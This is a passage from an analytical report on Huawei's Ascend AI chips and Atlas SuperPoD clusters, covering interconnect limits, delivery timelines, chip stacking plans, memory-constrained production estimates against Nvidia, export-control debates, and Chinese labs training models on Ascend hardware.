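Xu made a similar claim for the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would join 64 SuperPoDs. He said it would have 2.5 times as many processors as Colossus, the cluster run by Elon Musk's xAI, and 1.3 times the computing power. By those figures, each Ascend would have about half the computing power of one of xAI's processors, as one would expect if most of those were of the H100's generation. A full SuperCluster needs more than 520,000 Ascend 950DT chips, well above the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

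### Why 8,192 chips cannot all talk at full speed

Huawei connects the chips through UnifiedBus, a protocol it has been developing since 2019. Data centres usually run several protocols for different kinds of traffic, and translating between them takes time. UnifiedBus lets processors in different cabinets reach each other's memory directly, through one protocol. Huawei used the first version in CloudMatrix 384 and published the specifications of version 2.0 on the day of Xu's speech so other companies could build compatible products. Xu said Huawei had made optical links 100 times more reliable, extended their range to over 200 metres and cut the delay to 2.1 microseconds.

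Even with a common protocol, some chips are harder to reach than others. Nvidia's rack has a non-blocking network, which means it has enough switching capacity for all 72 packages to send data at full speed at once, whichever packages they send to. CloudMatrix 384 has one too, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot extend it to thousands of chips. Huawei instead arranges the Atlas 950 in levels. A cabinet holds 64 chips, 16 cabinets form a group of 1,024, and a further layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data going to another group passes through several shared links and slows down when they are busy.

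Xu's figure of 2 terabytes a second per chip is probably 1 in each direction. It measures how fast a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. His total of 16.3 petabytes a second, which he put at 62 times Nvidia's, is roughly the per-chip figure multiplied by 8,192. Per package, the links in Nvidia's new rack are nearly twice as fast as Huawei's.

To judge the whole system, a buyer would want to know its pairwise bandwidth, the speed at which any two chips can exchange data, and its bisection bandwidth, the maximum rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. Epoch AI notes that Huawei publishes neither.

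Some work should still run well on such a machine, especially large mixture-of-experts models. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip fewer to store and run, which helps when the chips are weak. The messages between experts are also very small, so communication speed is limited by how quickly a chip can send and receive each one, and wider links would add little. But the software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, or much of the extra computing power is wasted.

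Nvidia has a similar problem. Each package in its current rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to other packages in that rack, but only 100 to a package in another rack. A model that needs several racks might therefore suit Huawei's design better, if the links between groups are fast enough. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could narrow the gap this way but finds too little evidence from real workloads to say that it has.

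### What Huawei had delivered by late 2026

Huawei met the roadmap's first date, with the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In slides presented in April, Huawei (2026) still scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. Huawei Cloud was promoting services based on the 950DT by June, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei Cloud targets Agentic AI race with Ascend 950DT* (2026), but this doesn't show that customers were already using the chip.

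Sources disagree about when Huawei launched the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), says that Huawei rolled it out in late 2025. That is hard to believe, because Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* says that around March 2026 Huawei was still planning the commercial launch for the fourth quarter. Huawei first exhibited a working machine in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, says that this machine had 1,024 chips and 1 EFLOPS of computing power in FP8, an eighth of the full system. By Xu's own ratio, the single Nvidia NVL144 rack he had used for comparison has about 1.2 EFLOPS, more than the machine in Shanghai.

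In September 2026 Huawei said that the 950 SuperPoD was already in commercial use at scale, according to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) from the Chinese business site Caijing (财经网). If so, Huawei was slightly early, but it did not say how many systems were in use or how large they were. It did say that customers had more than 1,000 SuperPoDs built with the older 910C, up from 300 a year before. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) says that the 1,000 are 950 systems, but Caijing's report and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) both say that they are 910C systems.

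Most likely, Huawei was selling smaller versions of the Atlas 950 by September and had not yet delivered one with 8,192 chips. *华为轮值董事长汪涛* (王, 2026) reports that at the same conference Huawei described a new system of 4,096 chips as the largest in the industry. It could hardly have said so if a customer was already running one twice that size.

### Huawei Connect 2026

The new system was part of a revised roadmap that David Wang (Wang Tao), then the rotating chairman in charge, presented on 17 September 2026. Wang split the 960 into two chips, as Huawei had done with the 950. He moved the 960DT up three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR up one quarter, to the third quarter of 2027, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). The 970 stayed in 2028, and Wang added a 980 for 2029. Each is supposed to double computing power again.

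Wang said that development had gone better than expected and that performance would double. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), a report from the event, gives the 960DT's speeds as 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 PFLOPS in FP4. Xu had given the same figures a year earlier, so the doubling was already planned, and Huawei was now promising the same chip sooner. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950. If so, not having to wait for a new process may have helped Huawei bring the chip forward.

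The new date puts the 960DT only a quarter after the 950DT, the chip it is meant to replace. Either the 950DT will be Huawei's best chip for a very short time, or the two dates refer to different milestones. Caijing reports that the 960DT will be "ready" in the first quarter, which could mean that the design will be finished some time before large deliveries begin.

The systems' release dates have moved much less. Dong puts the air-cooled version of the 960 SuperPoD in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth, while Wang Jing's report in the *National Business Daily* puts the liquid-cooled one in the third. Xu had promised the fourth quarter, so the date has moved up by one quarter at most. The system is also much smaller than the Atlas 960 that Xu had announced, with 15,488 chips and 30 EFLOPS. Huawei's press release, published as newswit's *Huawei Launches the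 World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), calls the new system the Atlas 960E and lists 4,096 chips and 8 EFLOPS in FP8. It is unclear whether Huawei still plans to build the larger machine.

The most important technical change is in the optics. The 960E replaces the transceivers of CloudMatrix 384 with near-packaged optics (NPO), which turn electrical signals into light right beside the processor, so the signals lose less strength. Each of the new optical units, called Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits a second. Huawei says that 5,500 of them replace 48,000 ordinary modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs without a fault. The module counts are at least consistent, since 48,000 modules of 0.8 terabits a second have about the same total capacity as 5,500 of 7.2. The claimed power saving is substantial, at about 134 watts per Ascend.

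Huawei also argued that SuperPoDs make very large clusters more efficient. Wang said that in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from conventional servers, communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time. Caijing reported that in a simulation by one of Huawei's laboratories, building the cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips raised utilisation 2.75-fold. Li reported a rise from 20 to 35 per cent, or only 1.75-fold. Even the smaller gain would be valuable to a company training a large model, but a simulation is weak evidence for it.

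George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that Huawei had "achieved this upgrade in just a year" and that this would add to American anxiety. Huawei had by then announced the upgrade but not delivered it.

### LogicFolding and the gap to 2030

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The 970, due in late 2028, will be the first Ascend to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per chip to grow from about sevenfold to about 17.5-fold in 2027. Releasing the 960DT nine months earlier than planned does little to narrow this gap, because its 4 PFLOPS in FP4 is less than a third of what the B300 already offers.

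The forecast is based mainly on transistor density. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, which Huawei will probably use for the 970, to be only 20 per cent denser. Huawei plans to quadruple computing power between the 950 and the 970, so most of the increase has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Both make manufacturing harder, and Nvidia is enlarging its packages as well.

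Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more stacked logic dies. Manufacturers already stack memory, but they join the layers with solder bumps that are too large and too far apart for logic. LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding, which directly joins tiny copper pads on the dies. Stacking puts more transistors above each square millimetre of the package. It also lets some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of through a long wire across the die, which saves time and power. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 using 5-nanometre-class dies. Stacking would not make the transistors smaller, so Epoch AI expects such a chip to use more power and cost more than a true 1.4-nanometre one.

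Huawei is folding its Kirin phone chips first. It says that partial folding made the 2026 Kirin 54 per cent denser, cut its power use by 41 per cent and raised its top clock speed by 13 per cent. An AI chip is much harder to fold. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would, before counting bonding failures. A phone chip also gives off perhaps 10 watts of heat, while an Ascend gives off hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030, after the 960, 970 and 980.

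Nvidia will probably stack logic dies before Huawei does. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Feynman, the Nvidia generation due in 2028, will stack logic dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as the unstacked Ascend of that year. This part of the forecast is less certain than the rest because Nvidia has not released Feynman and could make one of the layers on an older process, which would reduce the advantage. Feynman could also be delayed, as Nvidia's Rubin Ultra racks reportedly have been. But it could be a year late and still arrive before the first folded Ascend, and TSMC's process would give Nvidia about twice SMIC's density even without stacking.

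## How many Ascend chips are made and what they do in use

### Estimates from Washington

On 12 June 2025, two days after Ren's interview appeared, Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000.

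The two figures may not measure the same thing. Kessler was talking about "production capacity", according to his full sentence as quoted by the journalist Colaco. Epoch AI counts finished chips, and many that Huawei finished in 2025 contained stockpiled TSMC dies and Korean memory. If Kessler meant only what Chinese factories could make from scratch, both figures could be right. But he added that "most or all of that" would go to companies in China, which sounds as if he meant finished chips.

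Kessler's figure of 200,000 was almost certainly too low as a count of finished chips. The market-research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2025, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Some of those may have been made in 2024, but Huawei would still have had to make very few chips in the second half of 2025 to stay under Kessler's limit.

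Kessler's department had also tried to limit where Ascend chips could go. In guidance in May 2025, it said Huawei had probably designed or made the 910B, 910C and 910D in breach of US export rules, so anyone using them without permission risked penalties. The department first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke the rules, then softened this to a warning about the risk.

By December officials were describing a much stronger Huawei. President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. In a report on the reasoning behind the decision, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to the commerce secretary, Bloomberg said White House officials had found that CloudMatrix 384 "performed as well as" Nvidia's NVL72. They had also considered estimates that Huawei's capacity to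 make the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026.

The comparison of systems is fair for total 16-bit arithmetic, but not for four-bit arithmetic or power use. The production estimate is much harder to defend. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was planning to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, and Epoch AI expects only 430,000. The officials may have been counting dies, since Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types, which would contain about 3 million dies.

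John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, correctly objected that CloudMatrix needed more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system, and that a country's total computing power mattered more than the output of one machine. He also doubted that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all" without TSMC, which may have been too pessimistic. Within about three months, Huawei had the 950PR in mass production, and that chip depends much more on SMIC.

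The estimates tended to suit the policies of the people using them. Officials who wanted to allow sales of Nvidia's chips had reason to see Huawei as strong, because withholding the chips achieves little if China can make equivalents. If Huawei was weak, the controls were working and Nvidia's H200s would give China something it couldn't make, so opponents of sales had reason to see it that way. Kessler gave his low figure while defending the controls to worried lawmakers, although he also warned them against "a false sense of security".

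Nvidia has a more direct interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained that the controls forced it to hand Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of that market before the controls, and called its Chinese competitors "giants" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). He may well believe this, but Nvidia would profit if Washington agreed with him.

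Nvidia's sales did not recover quickly after US approval, because by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. The first official confirmation that H200s were reaching China came at a House hearing on 14 July 2026, according to the congressional news service Legis1. At the hearing, members of both parties pressed Kessler about gaps in enforcement.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

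Epoch AI's model starts from memory. It estimates how much Huawei can get from each source and works out how many chips of each type that memory could supply. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. A 950 counts as 0.51 by its FP8 speed, and a 910C, which lacks FP8, counts as 0.76 by its FP16 speed. Applying those ratios to Epoch AI's median estimates gives:

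| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips and about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 880,000. Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips, and its average chip has about 15 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. The total computing power of Huawei's chips is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

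Epoch AI thinks this measure makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because CANN leaves more of the hardware idle than CUDA does. But the measure also leaves out memory speed, where Huawei is relatively strong. The chips in the table come to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output when measured that way.

Other forecasts for 2026 are similar or lower. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Bloomberg had reported in 2025 a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 two-die chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion. That is a 60 per cent increase, while Epoch AI forecasts that the number of chips will grow by almost 90 per cent. Both can be right if the average price falls,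 which is likely if half the chips are 950PRs with cheap memory.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

SMIC could probably make many more logic dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called this estimate conservative. It calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of that capacity for them. This is the most optimistic forecast of Huawei's manufacturing, but it covers only dies, which are not usable chips without memory.

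SMIC's yields are well below TSMC's, and turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend takes about eight months, compared with three for similar TSMC processes, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. SMIC therefore can't respond quickly to a surge in orders.

HBM is scarcer because China has only just begun making it in quantity. CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and a smaller share later, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Even with that 2026 share, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei.

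Until now Huawei has filled the gap with foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates what is left in four steps:

- Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes before the US restrictions, and Huawei received 80 per cent of them, or 166 million gigabytes.
- In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which needed 97 million gigabytes.
- About a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging, so those chips used up 122 million gigabytes.
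- The remaining 45 million gigabytes, after the same packaging losses, are enough for 280,000 910Cs.

HBM smuggled into China in 2025 left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 chips, which brings the total to the 430,000 in the table. Those chips provide more than a third of Huawei's computing power for 2026, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year.

After that, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, Huawei's output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because it would cost over $40 billion.

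The 1 per cent forecast leaves out chips like the 950PR, which don't use HBM. In 2026 the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM together come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei keeps building chips like the 950PR, the forecast is too low for what it could make without foreign memory, although Epoch AI sees no sign in the roadmap that it will.

Several of the model's assumptions are little more than educated guesses. Raising Huawei's share of the stockpile from 80 to 90 per cent would add 130,000 910Cs. The smuggling estimate is based on unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. The timing of CXMT's expansion matters most. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the rate forecast for 2026 only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these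 assumptions cut the number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

But even if Huawei made four times as many 950DTs as estimated, it would produce about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026, only 5 per cent of Nvidia's total. Epoch AI also modelled an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

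### Huawei's claim to lead in China

Xu told journalists at Huawei Connect on 17 September 2026 that Ascend was far from meeting demand in China, so Huawei had no plans for a general push abroad and had supplied only very small numbers to a few countries. He conceded that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was hard to measure, but said that on the data Huawei could gather, Ascend "should" already have overtaken Nvidia. These remarks come from Huawei's own English summary of the session, released on 30 September as *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026).

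The claim about demand is credible. Three weeks earlier, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the older chip had sold out and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

IDC's figures contradict the claim about market share, at least for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, or 34 per cent of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent in a year while Huawei's had grown by up to 90 per cent, so Huawei could have moved ahead by September. Huang's statement that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero" is much harder to reconcile with IDC's count, unless he was leaving out chips that reached China indirectly.

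Xu could also be right if he meant computing power. IDC counts chips, and 凤凰网 notes that IDC does not say which Nvidia products it included. A 910C has about five times the 16-bit speed of an H20. Huawei therefore supplied far more computing power if most of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H20s, but Nvidia was still ahead if many were H200s or Blackwells.

Huawei could lead the Chinese market with less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide output. It sells nearly all its chips in China, where US rules and Chinese policy both limit Nvidia's sales. Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere, including the powerful ones it can't freely export to China. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers together now have over half of their home market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models.

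Huawei spoke that day of the Atlas 950's commercial success, but Xu also told the journalists that the supply of 950PRs was not very large and that SuperPoDs built with the 950DT, the version for training, were still being tested. According to Huawei's summary, the company is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Liao said that a cluster of this size suits models of 10 to 40 trillion weights, which he expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training within two years. If all its chips are 950DTs, the cluster will need four fifths of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Either that estimate is too low or much of the cluster was not yet in place.

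### DeepSeek and the four-to-one ratio

DeepSeek, which had failed to train R2 on Ascend chips in 2025, optimised its next major model, V4, for Huawei's chips and released a preview in April 2026. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of V4's training on Ascend. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that "training" covers several stages. The expensive one is pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words of text. Much of what follows is closer to inference, because the model generates large numbers of answers for a scoring system to judge. Neither Huawei nor Reuters specified which stage had used Ascend.

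In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions in private, and a transcript leaked. In it he says DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. His estimate is more credible than most because he runs a laboratory that uses both companies' chips and did not expect the public to hear it.

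Cunningham tested Liang Wenfeng's ratio of four Ascends to one GB300, Nvidia's current Blackwell chip, separately for inference and training. In his model of inference, one GB300 has about three times the output of a 950DT. A published test provides a rougher check. A rack of 72 GB300s processed 79 billion tokens a day, so 4,000 of them would process about 4.4 trillion. Cunningham expects 16,000 Ascends to process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion in realistic conditions. The test used settings that favoured Nvidia, so Liang's ratio is reasonable and may slightly understate the Ascend's performance.

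For training, Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, which would make DeepSeek's 16,000 chips equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. The GB300 is only about five times as fast in raw arithmetic, but Ascend chips spend more of their time waiting for data or recovering from failures. The training estimate is less certain than the one for inference because Cunningham assumes that the 950DT trains no more efficiently than older Ascends, and the chip is too new for anyone to have published results from a large training run.

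Prices also favour using Ascend for inference. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Huawei's chip offers less than a third of the B300's arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar.

Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could handle all of DeepSeek's current inference and much of the later training. He estimates that the chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, compared with DeepSeek's current 3 to 10 trillion, if most requests go to V4 Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model. He found no evidence that DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips, and he thinks it still keeps its Nvidia hardware for the most important training runs.

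### LongCat 2.0

The best evidence that a company other than Huawei can pre-train a very large model on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a company known mainly for food delivery. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips, but it did not name the manufacturer.

Cunningham infers that the chips Meituan described were probably Ascend 910Bs. Meituan said that each had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The 910B has 64, while the 910C and the 950 have too much. The inference is reasonable, but another Chinese chip could also fit. The number of chips doesn't rule out other suppliers, since Cambricon alone shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025.

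The training run itself is plausible. LongCat uses an average of 48 billion of its weights for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham calculates that 50,000 910Bs would need about 33 days for this, assuming they run at 30 per cent of their peak speed and lose some time to failures. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model. That would be a clear improvement on DeepSeek's experience with R2, but Meituan has not published how long the run took, how often chips failed or how much of the chips' capacity the run used. Independent tests rank LongCat with Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

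Cunningham also considered a stronger model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which he estimates took a little over twice as much computing as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs could pre-train such a model in about 49 days, though it might take from 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days.

The final training run may be only a fifth of the work, because a laboratory also has to test designs and train smaller versions first. Cunningham therefore thinks that developing a model like K3 mostly on Huawei's hardware would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 950-generation chips for much of a year. Six or seven laboratories doing this at once would need 300,000 to 700,000 chips, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026.
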